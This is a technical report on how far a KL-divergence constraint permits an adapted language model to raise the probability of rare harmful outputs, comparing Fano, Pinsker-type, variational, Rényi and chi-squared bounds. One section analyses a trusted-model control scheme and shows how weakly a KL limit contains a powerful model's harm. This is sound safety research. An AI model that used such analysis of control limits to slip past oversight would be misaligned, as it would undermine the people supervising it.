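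An original probability below this value therefore guarantees a new probability below q. With a budget of 0.01 nats, keeping the probability of harmful output below one in a thousand requires an original probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ or less, which a well-filtered reference model might achieve. Keeping it below one in ten thousand requires about 10⁻⁴⁸. Keeping it below one in a million requires about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹, and no developer could show that a broad class of harmful responses is that unlikely.

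Control engineers have met the same difficulty. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, consider a controller that may violate a safety constraint with at most a given probability, although its designer knows the distribution of the random disturbances only approximately. The designer can allow for this by requiring a lower violation probability, called the perturbed risk level, under the assumed distribution. In their example, the true distribution is one of 25 bell curves, and a KL budget of 0.19 nats around a well-chosen central curve covers all of them. To guarantee at most 1 percent violations, the perturbed risk level under KL must be zero, so the design may not allow any violations under the assumed distribution. With the order of arguments used in this report, the exact equation gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which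 is effectively zero for a control engineer.

### The budget for a target probability

If neither p nor the acceptable rate is negotiable, the developer can only adjust δ. This direction needs no numerical search, because kl(q‖p) at the highest acceptable q is itself the required budget. A hand calculation is usually enough. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) proves that

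kl(q‖p) ≥ q · ln(q/p) − (q − p)

and the two sides are almost equal when both probabilities are small. To keep a one-in-a-billion output at or below one in a million, the calculation is 10⁻⁶ × ln(1000) = 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, minus 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, which gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

The last column of the following table shows how much each budget allows ordinary behaviour to change. It gives the largest possible increase, in percentage points, in the probability of something the reference model does half the time.

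| Highest acceptable rate of harm | Required KL budget (nats) | Largest increase from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a billion | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0014 points |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0084 points |
| 1 in a million | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 points |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.0128 | 8 points |
| 1 in ten | 1.75 | 50 points |

Suppose a developer would accept a rise in harmful outputs from one in a billion responses to one in a million. A KL budget small enough to guarantee that limit also prevents a behavior that appears in 50 percent of the reference model's responses from rising above 50.17 percent. This budget is far larger than the one derived from Pinsker's inequality, but it is still too small for most purposes of further training. If the harmful output may rise only tenfold, the more common behavior can rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

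A budget that leaves room for useful training, such as 0.0128 nats, already permits a millionfold increase in the probability of the harmful output. The conflict arises because KL divergence gives little weight to rare outputs. A tighter inequality wouldn't remove it, since these budgets are exact.

### Why the class counts and not the string

Usable weapon instructions can be worded in many ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference model could produce a million equally likely versions. If each exact text has probability 10⁻¹⁵, the whole class has probability 10⁻⁹.

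The p in the equation is the probability of the whole class. In the worst case at 0.01 nats, the adapted model raises the probability of each of the million texts by the same factor of 795,000. The class then makes up 0.08 percent of responses, but each text has a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a filter that looked for one specific text would on average find less than one match in a billion responses.

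An adapted model that concentrates on a single text needs a larger KL divergence to produce the same amount of harm. The increase is the second of the three terms in the decomposition of KL(P‖Q). If the text makes up a share s of the harmful class under the reference model, and the adapted model produces no other harmful text, this term equals q · ln(1/s). Raising the probability of the class from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 percent requires 0.0128 nats if the model keeps the original proportions. If it produces only one of the million texts, the second term adds 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.0138 nats, for a total of 0.0266 nats. Under a fixed budget of 0.01 nats, a single text can reach only 0.039 percent, about half the rate possible for the whole class.

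Using the probability of one known text would therefore underestimate the worst case by half. The error is moderate because even a millionfold mistake in p enters only through a logarithm, but it becomes serious for extremely improbable strings. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found has a probability of about e^−1340 under Llama 2-chat, and a budget of 0.01 nats could raise that to at most 7.5 in a million. This is about a hundred times less than the limit for a one-in-a-billion class, so a low limit for one odd string is little evidence about harm that the model can express in ordinary language.

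Researchers can measure the total probability of a class directly when its definition is simple enough. In one set of experiments, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a list of bad words and calculates the total probability of bad outputs analytically. A class such as "usable weapon instructions" has no such list. Each wording left out of the definition lowers the calculated p, and therefore the calculated worst case, even though the adapted model can still produce that wording.

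## How do the bounds that divide KL by the logarithm of rarity compare?

Under a KL budget δ of 0.01 nats, an output with an original probability p of one in a billion can rise to a probability q of at most 0.0795 percent, but finding that limit requires solving kl(q‖p) = δ numerically. *Fano's inequality for random variables* also starts from the exact solution, calls it "unreadable", and turns to explicit formulas. An explicit formula shows more clearly how the limit depends on δ and p, and can be used in longer proofs.

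Several of these formulas are logarithmic bounds, meaning that they divide the KL budget by ln(1/p), the logarithm of the event's rarity, which is 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion event. They differ in what they add to the budget before dividing, which can be far larger than the budget when the budget is small.

### Fano's inequality

For a single event, Fano's inequality takes the form

q ≤ (δ + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

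To derive it, write out the logarithms in the binary KL divergence:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q)

Here h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and h(q) is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. Dropping the middle term and replacing h(q) with ln 2 therefore cannot increase the right side, so kl(q‖p) ≥ q · ln(1/p) − ln 2. Since kl(q‖p) is at most δ, solving for q gives the bound.

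With p = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, the result is 3.39 percent, about 43 times the exact limit. Nearly all of it comes from the constant, since the formula gives 3.34 percent even with a budget of zero, when the two models are identical. For budgets below about 0.0023 nats, the formula is looser than Pinsker's inequality, whose bound shrinks to zero with the budget.

The bound becomes looser at the step that replaces the entropy with ln 2. A coin that lands heads 0.0795 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.0065 nats, less than a hundredth of ln 2.

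The constant matters little in the proofs for which statisticians use Fano's inequality. These proofs typically show that no method can reliably identify which of N candidate distributions produced some data. Suppose N is one million and the candidates' KL divergences from a common reference distribution average 3 nats. If the data came from the reference distribution, a method's probability of naming a given candidate would average one in a million across the candidates. Fano's inequality then limits the method's average chance of naming the true candidate to (3 + 0.69)/13.8, or 26.7 percent, so every method must fail at least 73 percent of the time on average. The constant, 0.69, accounts for only 5 of the 26.7 percentage points.

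In other applications the divergence grows without limit. *Fano's inequality for random variables* uses the single-event form to prove Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the sample grows. When a fair coin lands heads in 60 percent of tosses, the relevant divergence is 0.020 nats per toss, or 201 nats over 10,000 tosses, and ln 2 is a third of a percent of that total. For a developer with a budget of 0.01 nats, however, ln 2 is 69 times the budget.

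With large budgets, the formula is very accurate for rare events too. At 10 nats, the formula and the exact limit both give about 51.6 percent for a one-in-a-billion event, differing by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They agree this closely because a coin that lands heads 51.6 percent of the time has almost the full entropy of ln 2.

### Variants of Fano's inequality

One variant replaces ln 2 with ln(2 − p), which tightens the limit for common events. If the reference model complies with a request half the time and the budget is 0.01 nats, the original formula gives a limit of 101 percent, which excludes nothing. The variant gives 60 percent, and the exact limit is 57.1 percent. For a one-in-a-billion event, the two formulas give the same limit to nine decimal places.

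*Fano's inequality for random variables* derives a further version from this one:

q ≤ 0.21 + 0.79p + δ/ln(1/p)

It replaces the fraction ln(2 − p)/ln(1/p) with a straight line that lies above it everywhere. The line is far too high when p is small. For the harmful output, it is 21 percentage points, while the fraction is 3.3. The last term, the only one that depends on the budget, adds 0.05 points for a budget of 0.01 nats, which brings the limit to 21.05 percent.

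All the bounds in this family also hold for averages over many prompts, even if each prompt has its own reference distribution and harmful event, because the binary KL divergence between two average probabilities never exceeds the average of the per-prompt divergences. Inserting the average KL divergence and the average original probability into the formula therefore bounds the average new probability, but not the probability for any particular prompt.

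### Refinements of Pinsker's inequality that use p

Another approach is to keep the form of Pinsker's inequality and improve its coefficient. Pinsker's inequality says that kl(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)², whatever p is. In *A distribution dependent refinement of Pinsker's inequality*, Ordentlich and Weinberger characterised the best coefficient for a given reference distribution. For a single event, their result is

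kl(q‖p) ≥ φ(p) · (q − p)², where φ(p) = ln((1 − p)/p) / (1 − 2p)

The coefficient φ(p) is 2 at p = 1/2, which is Pinsker's inequality again, and rises as the event becomes rarer. It is never below 2 or below ln(1/p), so a simpler bound follows:

q ≤ p + √( δ / max{ln(1/p), 2} )

At p = 10⁻⁹ the coefficient is 20.7. For a budget of 0.01 nats, this lowers the limit from Pinsker's 7.1 percent to 2.2 percent, which is still 28 times the exact value.

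The proof in *Fano's inequality for random variables* shows why so much slack remains. It fixes p and minimizes the ratio of kl(q‖p) to (q − p)² over q. This ratio is half a weighted average of the curvature 1/(x(1 − x)) over the points x between p and q. It is convex in q, and by symmetry its minimum is at q = 1 − p, where it equals φ(p). The inequality is therefore exact for a model that goes from one harmful response in a billion to one harmless response in a billion, which takes 20.7 nats. At the largest q that 0.01 nats allows, the true ratio is about 15,800, but the formula has to use φ(p), about 20.7, because it must hold for every q.

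The refinement has to be applied to the harmful event itself. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* gives the corresponding bound on total variation distance, which covers all events at once. Its coefficient depends on how close any event's original probability comes to one half from above. If no single response has a probability above 1 percent, some event has a probability between 50 and 50.5 percent, so the coefficient is at most 2.00007, practically the same as Pinsker's.

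A different refinement goes back to Katalin Marton and Paul-Marie Samson. Raginsky and Sason (2014), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*, describe a breakthrough by Marton, who used inequalities between KL divergence and distances to show that certain random quantities rarely stray far from their typical values. For an event whose probability rises, the refined inequality is

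kl(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)² / (2q)

The bound kl(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q), for p < q, follows from a small change to the proof of Pinsker's inequality. That proof writes kl(q‖p) as the integral of (q − x)/(x(1 − x)) from p to q, then replaces 1/(x(1 − x)) by its lower bound of 4. Since x is at most q in this range and 1 − x is at most 1, 1/q is also a valid lower bound. It is larger than 4, and so gives a tighter bound, when q is below one quarter. The remaining integral is again (q − p)²/2.

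Setting the divergence to at most δ and solving the quadratic gives

q ≤ p + δ + √(δ² + 2pδ)

When p is much smaller than δ, this is almost exactly 2δ, or 2 percent for a budget of 0.01 nats. Unlike Pinsker's allowance, this limit is proportional to the budget, so cutting δ a hundredfold lowers it a hundredfold. But it contains no logarithm of rarity, so it is still 2 percent for an event with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

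Statisticians value the inequality because it gives much better estimates of small error rates. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), which studies classifiers that decide by voting, uses it to limit how far an observed error rate can exceed the true one. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses it in the other direction, to infer the highest plausible error rate from a test. Suppose a test of 300 responses finds no harmful one. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at most 7.1 percent using Pinsker's inequality, 2.0 percent using the refined inequality, and 1.0 percent using the exact equation.

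The textbook's general form of the inequality holds for both orders of the KL arguments, which limits its usefulness here. With the arguments reversed, the exact limit at 0.01 nats is about 1 percent, so no formula that holds for both orders can go below that.

### A bound that works for small budgets

A better formula comes from the Gibbs variational formula, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Give every response x a score f(x). The formula says that

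average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln( average of e^f under Q )

To prove the formula, let Z be the average of e^f under Q, and define a distribution that gives each response x the probability Q(x) · e^(f(x)) / Z. The KL divergence of P from this distribution is KL(P‖Q), minus the average of f under P, plus ln Z. This is at least zero because a KL divergence cannot be negative, and rearranging gives the formula.

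Now let the score be λ for every harmful response and 0 for every other response, with λ above zero. The average score under the adapted model is λq. Under the reference model, the average of e^f is 1 − p + p · e^λ. This gives

λq ≤ δ + ln( 1 + p(e^λ − 1) )

Dividing by λ gives an upper limit on q. This limit holds for every positive λ, so we look for a λ that makes it low.

Setting λ = ln(1/p) turns the formula into the variant of Fano's inequality with ln(2 − p), and *Fano's inequality for random variables* gives this derivation as the shortest proof of that variant. This λ gives each harmful response a weight of 1/p, or a billion in the running example, so about half of the responses from the reweighted distribution are harmful. Fano's inequality is therefore very accurate when the budget allows harm to reach about 50 percent, and very loose when the budget allows much less.

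A small budget calls for a smaller weight. Choosing e^λ = 1 + δ/p makes the average weight exactly 1 + δ, and the bound becomes

q ≤ ( δ + ln(1 + δ) ) / ln(1 + δ/p)

This bound replaces the constant ln 2 with ln(1 + δ), which is never larger than δ. With p = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.01995 and the denominator is 16.1, so the bound is 0.124 percent. This is about one and a half times the exact value, compared with 43 times for Fano's inequality. As the budget δ approaches zero, the bound approaches 2p, which is two in a billion in this example.

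An even smaller weight does better. Let r = δ/ln(1/p), the budget divided by the logarithm of rarity, and choose e^λ = 1 + r/p. Then

q ≤ ( δ + ln(1 + r) ) / ln(1 + r/p)

In the running example, r is 0.000483, which gives a limit of 0.0801 percent. You can calculate this on a pocket calculator, and it is within one percent of the exact limit, 0.0795 percent.

Every choice of λ gives a bound at or above the exact limit, and the best λ gives the limit itself, because the binary KL divergence is the maximum of λq − ln(1 + p(e^λ − 1)) over λ. At 0.01 nats, the best weight e^λ is about 795,000, compared with ten million and 483,000 for the two choices above.

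### The bounds side by side

The following table gives each limit for an original probability of 10⁻⁹. "Variational A" is the formula with e^λ = 1 + δ/p, and "Variational B" is the one with e^λ = 1 + r/p.

| KL budget δ (nats) | Fano | Ordentlich–Weinberger | Marton–Samson | Variational A | Variational B | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.35% | 0.695% | 0.200% | 0.0145% | 0.00972% | 0.00955% |
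| 0.01 | 3.39% | 2.20% | 2.00% | 0.124% | 0.0801% | 0.0795% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% | 6.95% | 20.0% | 1.06% | 0.681% | 0.679% |
| 1 | 8.17% | 22.0% | no limit | 8.17% | 5.92% | 5.91% |
| 8 | 41.9% | 62.1% | no limit | 44.7% | 42.1% | 41.9% |

Of the Fano, Ordentlich–Weinberger and Marton–Samson bounds, Marton–Samson is the tightest below about 0.012 nats, Fano is the tightest above about 0.025 nats, and Ordentlich–Weinberger is the tightest in between. Variational A is tighter than all three at every value in the table below 1 nat. It equals Fano's inequality at 1 nat, and Fano's inequality is tighter above that.

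At a billion responses a day and a budget of 0.01 nats, Fano's inequality caps harmful outputs at 34 million a day, Marton–Samson at 20 million, and Variational A at 1.24 million. The true worst case is 795,000. A developer who only needs a number is better off solving the exact equation. The variational formulas are more useful for a quick check, or for a proof in which δ and p stay unspecified.

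*Fano's inequality for random variables* describes both Fano's inequality and the Ordentlich–Weinberger form as essentially optimal, which they are for its applications. There, δ/ln(1/p) is typically a sizeable fraction, such as one half, so adding a few percentage points changes little and taking the square root only raises it to 0.71. In the running example, the ratio is 0.000483 and its square root is 0.022, about 45 times as large.

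### The plain ratio is a floor

The additions are needed because an adapted model can exceed the plain ratio δ/ln(1/p) without exceeding its KL budget. For a one-in-a-billion event and a budget of 0.01 nats, the model can exceed the ratio's value of 0.048 percent, or 483,000 harmful outputs per billion responses.

When q is at least p, the binary KL divergence satisfies

kl(q‖p) ≤ q · ln(1/p)

The divergence is at most q · ln(1/p). Its first term, q · ln(q/p), is the sum of q · ln(1/p) and q · ln q, and q · ln q is never positive. Its second term, (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), is never positive either, because 1 − q is no larger than 1 − p.

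In the worst case, kl(q‖p) equals δ, so the inequality implies that q is at least δ/ln(1/p). The plain ratio is therefore a lower limit on the worst case. In the running example, a model that produces harm in 0.048 percent of its responses needs a KL divergence of only 0.0058 nats. The remaining 0.0042 nats allow the rate to rise to 0.0795 percent.

The ratio is too low because it divides by ln(1/p), which is 20.7 nats. Each harmful response contributes ln(q/p) to the average, the logarithm of how much more likely harm has become, which is 13.6 nats in the worst case. Subtracting 1 because all other responses become slightly less likely leaves 12.6, and 0.01/12.6 gives the correct 0.0795 percent.

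The plain ratio's error shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the exact limit is 1.65 times the plain ratio at p = 10⁻⁹ and still 1.28 times the ratio at p = 10⁻¹⁸. The two come within 10 percent of each other only once p falls to about 10⁻⁴⁹.

The ratio is badly wrong for very small budgets. For a budget of 10⁻⁹ nats and an original probability of 10⁻⁹, it gives 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹. This is less than a twentieth of the original probability, so even an unchanged model would exceed the supposed bound. The true worst case is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

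A similar ratio appears as an upper limit in Birgé's lemma, which is discussed in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. The lemma pairs each of N distributions with its own event, where the events do not overlap and together cover every outcome. It limits the smallest probability that any of the distributions gives to its own event. The limit is either an average KL divergence divided by ln N or a number that falls from 0.76 at N = 2 towards 0.64 as N grows, whichever is larger. The ratio therefore matters only when it exceeds 0.64. The lemma does not support using the ratio as an upper limit on the probability of one rare event under one adapted model.

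### Using a trusted model to restrain a powerful one

The logarithmic scaling also matters for a scheme in which a developer runs a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker, trusted one. At each step, the system blends the two models' output probabilities, weighting the powerful model as heavily as possible while keeping the blend within a fixed KL divergence of the trusted model.

If the outside world responds to a given text in the same way whichever system produced it, the limit also applies to everything that follows from the text, by the data-processing inequality. The event A can then be a successful cyberattack or a wrong medical treatment, and p is the probability that the trusted model would have caused it.

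Suppose the safeguards around the trusted model fail once in a billion uses. Under a KL budget of 0.01 nats, the same safeguards could fail about once in 1,260 uses of the blended model. Evidence that they contain the trusted model is therefore weak evidence that they will contain the blend.

The budget must also be large enough for the powerful model to be useful. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to prescribe, and the trusted model picks each half the time. If the powerful model always picks the right drug, the blend needs a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to do the same. The same budget would allow the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm to rise to 4.2 percent.

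Tightening the KL limit still restrains rare harm more than common behaviour. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats reduces the largest possible increase in a fifty-fifty behaviour tenfold, but it reduces the maximum probability of the one-in-a-billion harm about 67-fold, to 0.0012 percent, which is still about 12,000 times the original probability. If a task needs only slight shifts in common choices, a very tight limit can therefore preserve a fair part of the benefit while removing most of the allowed harm.

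### Why "multiplicative" is the wrong name

People sometimes call logarithmic bounds multiplicative, to distinguish them from additive bounds such as Pinsker's. The name partly fits, since the plain ratio multiplies the budget by 1/ln(1/p). But these bounds do not have the form q ≤ c · p, as the name suggests. Under a limit of that form, an event that starts a thousand times rarer would stay a thousand times rarer in the worst case.

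By contrast, logarithmic bounds fall slowly as the event becomes rarer. With a budget of 0.01 nats, lowering the original probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² reduces the Variational A bound only from 0.124 to 0.087 percent.

A cleverer proof can't turn a KL budget into a multiplicative bound either. Raising an event's probability from p to c · p takes a KL divergence of about p · (c · ln c − c + 1), as long as c · p is small. For any fixed c, this divergence shrinks in proportion to p, so it falls below any given budget once the event is rare enough. With c = 1,000, the divergence is about 5,900 times p, so a budget of 0.01 nats allows a thousandfold increase for any event with an original probability below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Guaranteeing that harm stays within a fixed multiple of its original probability requires a constraint on something other than the average log ratio.

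## Which other constraints keep a rare event rare?

A constraint keeps a rare event rare only if it penalises large ratios P/Q. KL divergence penalises them weakly, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Some other measures penalise them far more, and some hardly at all.

### The price of a large ratio

Many of these measures have the form

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · f( P(x)/Q(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Statisticians call them f-divergences. Choosing f(y) = y · ln y gives KL divergence, (y − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, ½|y − 1| gives total variation distance, and −ln y gives the reversed KL divergence, KL(Q‖P).

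Adding a multiple of y − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because y = P/Q averages 1 over the reference model's responses. For every smooth f we can therefore pick the version whose slope at y = 1 is zero, such as y · ln y − y + 1 for KL and y − 1 − ln y for reversed KL. Nearly all of the divergence then comes from the harmful event, because the ratios for harmless responses stay close to 1.

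In the worst case, every harmful response has the same ratio y = q/p, and the event contributes p · f(y) = q · f(y)/y. The factor f(y)/y is the divergence for each unit of probability that ends up on harm. If the probability of harm rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, y is a million, and the factor is 12.8 under KL, almost a million under chi-squared, and just under 1 under reversed KL. Multiplying by q = 0.001 gives divergences of 0.0128, 1,000 and 0.001.

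Birghila and colleagues prove what happens when the budget δ stays fixed and the original probability goes to zero. If the price grows without limit as y grows, the worst case shrinks to zero as well, at a rate that follows from setting p · f(q/p) equal to δ. If the price levels off at some ceiling c, the worst case approaches a fixed share ℓ of all responses, which solves

ℓ · c + f(1 − ℓ) = δ

The first term comes from harmful responses and the second from harmless ones, which have lost a share ℓ of their probability. The equation no longer contains the original probability p. Among the paper's examples, this happens with the triangle discrimination, where f(y) = (y − 1)²/(y + 1), and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At a budget of 0.01, they allow harm in 1.0 and 1.4 percent of responses respectively, however rare it was originally. Total variation distance falls outside the theorem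 because its f has a kink at 1, but it behaves the same way.

A budget of 0.01 is stricter under some divergences than others, so comparing the limits at equal budgets would be misleading. Each budget in the next table is instead just large enough to let a behaviour rise from 50 percent under the reference model to 60 percent. The last two columns give the worst case for harmful outputs under that budget.

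| Constraint | Budget | Starting from 10⁻⁹ | Starting from 10⁻¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Reversed KL | 0.0204 | 2.02% | 2.02% |
| KL | 0.0201 | 0.152% | 0.061% |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 6.3 in a million | 2 in 10 billion |
| Max-divergence | 0.182 | 1.2 in a billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

All five constraints allow the same change in the common behaviour, but the loosest limit on the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm is more than 80 million times the tightest.

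### Reversed KL

The reversed divergence KL(Q‖P) averages ln(Q/P) over the reference model's responses. Schulman and colleagues used this order in their trust region. Grouping the responses into harmful and harmless ones gives

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ δ

When p is tiny, the first term almost vanishes, because it multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by p. The inequality reduces to −ln(1 − q) ≤ δ, so the worst case is

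q ≈ 1 − e^(−δ)

At 0.01 nats this is 0.995 percent. In the running example, that means almost 10 million harmful outputs a day, about 12 times the limit under ordinary KL. The reference model practically never produces the harmful output, so the increase hardly affects an average over its responses. That average reflects only the one percent drop in the probability of everything else. A reversed limit also loses the one absolute guarantee of ordinary KL, that an output impossible under the reference model stays impossible. Under the reversed limit, such an output can reach about one percent.

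Reversed KL does prevent the adapted model from entirely dropping an answer that the reference model sometimes gives, because it becomes infinite in that case. Ordinary KL permits this change, so a developer may have good reason to use reversed KL to preserve variety. The sum of the two is the Jeffreys divergence, which has the properties of both but is hardly stricter than ordinary KL for rare harm. With a budget of 0.01, it lowers the worst-case probability of harm from 0.0795 to 0.074 percent.

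### Chi-squared and max-divergence

For a single event, the chi-squared divergence is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this to at most δ and solving for q gives

q ≤ p + √( δ · p(1 − p) )

The two-ratio model reaches this limit exactly. When p is much smaller than δ, the limit is close to √(δp). With a budget of 0.01, the probability of the one-in-a-billion output can rise to about 3.2 in a million, or 3,160 cases a day. Making the harmful output a billion times rarer in the reference model lowers the chi-squared limit by a factor of about 31,600, but it lowers the worst case under a KL budget of 0.01 nats by a factor of only 2.6.

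Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q over all responses. If it is at most D, no response becomes more than e^D times as likely, and neither does any set of responses:

q ≤ e^D · p

If the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model is at most c for every response, then q ≤ c · p for every event, where q and p are the event's probabilities under the new and reference models. Conversely, this bound holds for every event only if every ratio is at most c, because a single response is also an event.

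### The Rényi bound

The Rényi divergences fill the range between KL and max-divergence. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) )^α

Rényi divergence gives more weight to large probability ratios as its order α increases. It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and max-divergence as α grows without limit. At α = 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

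A bound on the harmful event follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors:

1. Write q as the sum of Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) over all harmful responses x.
2. Hölder's inequality says that this sum is at most [ Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^α ]^(1/α), multiplied by [ Σ Q(x) ]^((α−1)/α), with both sums over harmful responses.
3. The second sum is p. Extending the first sum to all responses can only increase it, and it then equals e^((α−1)·D_α).

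Putting these together gives

q ≤ ( p · e^(D_α) )^((α−1)/α)

At order 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the bound is the square root of p · e^(D₂). At infinite order, the exponent is 1 and the bound becomes the max-divergence bound. As the order falls to 1, the exponent falls to 0 and the bound rises to 1, so this argument gives no useful bound under a KL constraint.

For small budgets the Hölder bound is loose. Even with a budget of zero, it gives √p at order 2, which is 31,600 times the original probability. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, give the exact worst case, which solves

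p^(1−α) · q^α + (1 − p)^(1−α) · (1 − q)^α = e^((α−1)·δ)

The following table compares the two for a one-in-a-billion output and a budget of 0.01 nats at each order.

| Order α | Hölder bound, per billion responses | Exact worst case, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | no limit | 795,000 |
| 1.1 | 152 million | 396,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 million | 29,500 |
| 2 | 31,800 | 3,170 |
| 5 | 64 | 33 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
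| Infinite (max-divergence) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The budgets in this table are equal in nats, but some of the constraints are stricter than others. A max-divergence budget of 0.01 also prevents a behaviour with a probability of 50 percent from rising above 50.5 percent, while a KL budget of 0.01 lets it reach 57.1 percent.

In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) derive the same event bound from a variational formula. Their divergence has an extra factor of 1/α, so their numbers need converting. They consider the corresponding KL formula (the Gibbs variational formula) unsuitable for rare events, where relative errors matter more than absolute ones.

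The difference between Rényi and KL constraints is clearest in systems with many parts. The chance that a fair coin lands heads in at least 60 percent of 10,000 tosses is no more than about e^−201. Suppose we replace the coin with another process, whose tosses may be dependent. If its Rényi divergence of order 2 from the original is 10 nats over the whole sequence, the probability of the event is still below e^−95. If we know only that the KL divergence is 10 nats, the probability could be about 5 percent.

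### What rare-event statisticians found

Engineers and insurers have to estimate events that are missing from their data. Blanchet and Murthy give the example of a designer who has 200 years of wind records and needs the speed that New York's wind exceeds only once in 1,000 years. The usual approach fits a distribution to the largest observations and extrapolates. To allow for errors in the fitted distribution, they can look for the worst-case distribution within a chosen divergence of it.

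With KL divergence the result is extremely pessimistic. Blanchet and Murthy state that every KL neighbourhood, however small, contains a distribution whose tail probabilities shrink only like one over the squared logarithm of the original ones. (Their formal proposition for power-law tails has a cube in place of the square.)

A short calculation confirms the squared form. Let u be the probability that the original distribution exceeds some level, and suppose a new distribution exceeds that level with probability 1/(1 + ln(1/u))². The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. It exceeds the one-in-a-billion level 0.21 percent of the time and the one-in-10¹⁸ level 0.055 percent of the time. Mixing 5 percent of it into the original distribution brings the divergence below 0.01 nats and divides both figures by about twenty. This one distribution inflates every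 level of the tail, although the exact KL limit concerns only one event at a time.

Blanchet and Murthy therefore use Rényi divergences of order α > 1. The worst-case tail is roughly the original tail raised to the power (α − 1)/α, the exponent in the Hölder bound. At order 2, a tail that falls like 1/x⁴ becomes one that falls like 1/x². The budget does not affect this exponent, so the order matters more than the budget in the far tail. In one example, they fit 48 years of rainfall data from south-west England and estimate that the heaviest daily rainfall in a century is 98.6 millimetres. Allowing an order-2 divergence of 0.05 gives a usable safety margin, raising the estimate to about 132 millimetres.

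Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain why the order of the Rényi divergence matters. KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio, which is enough to bound ordinary averages. But the probability of a rare event depends on how often the log ratio is very large, and bounding that requires control of all its moments. They therefore limit the Rényi divergence at a range of orders, with a separate limit for each, chosen to match the kind of tail error they want to guard against.

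Small changes in a model's parameters cause the same difficulty. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) study the percentage change in a rare event's probability, p, when a parameter moves slightly. The standard bound on this change, a Cramér–Rao bound, grows in proportion to 1/√p. For example, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 6 with a probability of about one in a billion. Raising the mean to 0.01 increases this probability by about 6 percent. The Cramér–Rao bound permits an increase of about 32,000 percent, while Dupuis and colleagues' bound permits 6.4 percent.

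Chi-squared budgets are still too loose for some purposes. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies measures such as the average of the worst one percent of losses. A KL budget can make such a measure infinite, even when the original distribution has a finite mean. A chi-squared budget can raise an event's probability to roughly the square root of its original value, so a loss that occurs once in a trillion cases under the original distribution may occur about once in a million. For exponential losses, Deo proves that a chi-squared budget eventually doubles the measured risk as one looks further into the tail. For power-law losses, the worst-case risk grows roughly like the square of the original.

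Deo's remedy combines a divergence whose f grows faster than any power of the ratio with a careful fit of the original tail. One such function is f(y) = e^(y−1) − y. With a budget of 0.01, a one-in-a-billion event could rise to about 17 in a billion. This is close to max-divergence, where the limit is proportional to the original probability, but it doesn't put a fixed cap on every ratio.

### Picking the best of 64 responses

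Some ways of adapting a model automatically cap the ratios. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n is harmful. The chance of that is at most np, so q ≤ np however the reward model scores the responses.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio for each response as n · F^(n−1), where F is the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores no higher. The ratio is close to n only for responses at the very top of the ranking.

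Best-of-n sampling with n = 64 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm to at most 64 in a billion. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.17 nats for n = 64. Some other model at that divergence produces the harmful output in 17.6 percent of its responses, 2.7 million times the best-of-64 limit, and a developer who knew only the KL divergence could not rule out that rate.

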